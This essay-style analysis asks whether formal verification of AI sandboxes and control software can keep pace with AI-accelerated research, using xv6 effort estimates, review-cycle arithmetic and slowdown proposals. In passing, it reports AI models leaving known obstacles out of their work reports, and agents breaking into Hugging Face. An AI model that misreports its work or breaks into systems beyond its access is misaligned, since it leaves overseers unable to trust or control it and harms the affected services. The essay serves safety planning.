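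Some careful forecasters have recently been too conservative. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. This is a good reason to prepare for the earlier dates, even though the doubling is uncertain.

We can roughly estimate when a verified stack might be ready by scaling up the work of verifying xv6. Suppose a laboratory could reduce the software that confines its agents to 100,000 lines, about 15 times the size of xv6. If the work grew in proportion to the code, it would take about 14 person-years, or eight months for 20 experts. If it grew with the square of the code's length, as the rule of thumb based on seL4 assumes, it would take about 210 person-years, or more than ten years for the same team.

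The proofs would be finished before OpenAI's March 2028 target under the lower estimate, but after every date above under the higher one. Better agents could reduce both estimates, but neither includes models of graphics processors and network devices, or the time needed to install the software. Open-world guarantees will probably come later still. Confirming a one-in-a-million error rate for a single water tank would take nearly six years of observation, and most systems are much harder to model.

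### Why the order matters

AISI's *Technical primer* argues that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what new models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. This is partly because safety checks take time.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and a safety review takes three. If research doubles in speed, a new model arrives every three months, just as the previous review ends. If it triples, a new model arrives every two months, and the reviewers fall another month behind with each one. The company then has to shorten its reviews, wait for them to finish, or use models to help build the next ones before their reviews are complete.

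More code could also overwhelm human reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. AISI warns that companies may have to let AI systems check other AI systems, and any errors the checkers miss could affect the next generation of models.

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI would let it make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

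Secure sandboxes, access controls and logs are among the best uses of verification. But Anthropic may need them before a verified stack is ready, so it will have to rely on ordinary security for much of its protection at first.

### Using the same labour for verification

The best reply is that faster AI research also provides more labour for safety. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

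Agent time is already plentiful. The agents that worked on xv6 ran for a combined 2,153 hours, or about 269 eight-hour days. iXBT reports that in October OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 such days of work per researcher every day. At that rate, about 47 researchers would use as much agent time in a day as the xv6 project used in 102 days.

METR's finding also supports this side of the argument. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and proving a stated theorem is that kind of task. Provers may therefore improve faster than AI's general research ability.

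Proofs also reduce how much we need to trust the AI system doing the work. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work (thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A proof checker would still reject an invalid proof from such a model. But if the model wrote a specification and didn't mention that a requirement was missing, the checker would accept a valid proof of that specification, and people might not notice the omission.

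More labour can't shorten every part of a project. If AI can't speed up a share f of the original work, then

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ f

In the earlier example, making the proof a hundred times faster cut a 36-month project to about 18 months, just enough to keep pace with AI research that had doubled in speed. If AI also made the specification instant, the rollout would still take 12 months, so the project could be at most three times as fast.

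OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in AI research, and computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next year, although it isn't confident about this. Verification will keep up only if its slow parts delay it no more than computing power and experiments delay AI research.

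| Work | What more AI labour can do | What it still has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and their repair | Nearly all of it | Computer time to check them |
| Shared definitions of languages and hardware | Write them and translate existing proofs | Research groups agreeing on one version |
| Specifications | Draft them and look for gaps | People deciding what they want |
| World models | Suggest models and useful experiments | Measurements of the real system |
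| Verified chips | Prove that the design is correct | Factories, and replacement of old chips |
| Rollout | Adapt software and prepare updates | Owners and regulators |

Galois thinks AI makes it possible to finish the shared definitions much faster than before, if researchers merge and improve existing tools rather than keep inventing new ones. Somebody still has to persuade competing research groups to use the same definitions.

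If proofs replace some human code review, they will also speed up AI research, which is an awkward side effect. Verifying sandboxes and access controls first, and training code later, would reduce this problem because it would make the research safer without speeding it up much.

### What a slowdown would buy

Christiano leans towards slowing down now, to allow time to set up the security and oversight needed to stop later if necessary. Anthropic has called for a way for laboratories in several countries to slow or pause together and verify that the others are doing the same.

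Suppose a verified stack takes 18 months to build and install. If AI research runs at twice its old pace during that time, models will improve by three years' worth of progress at the old pace instead of 18 months' worth, so the finished stack will have to contain much more capable systems.

A slowdown would help most with rollout, measurements of the real world and agreement among people, because AI labour speeds these up least. It would probably do little for proofs and might delay better provers. That delay would matter little for now, because existing provers can already handle much of the work that is held up by a lack of specifications and expert attention.

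A slowdown would also free computing power, but that power might go to other AI models instead of verification. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This was one short restriction at one company, but it suggests that a slowdown won't provide more resources for verification unless the agreement reserves them.

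### Who has committed labour to it

The clearest commitment comes from ARIA, a public funder. Its director, Ammann (2026), justifies the programme by arguing that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. She expects the same gap in science, engineering and decision-making, and wants to use AI to close it. But the programme doesn't oblige any AI company to use the tools it funds.

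Between January and September, the recorded time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, growing faster after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. That category covers much more than formal verification. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI does not commit any particular share of agent time to proofs.

Anthropic has used its agents to prove theorems about 123 open-source libraries, so at least one AI company is willing to spend agent time on verification. A stronger commitment would be to reserve a set share of agent time for verifying the software that confines the company's own models, and increase that share as research speeds up. OpenAI already publishes how many days of agent work it uses and what kinds of tasks the agents do. If OpenAI added a category for verification, outsiders could see whether that work was growing as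 fast as the rest.
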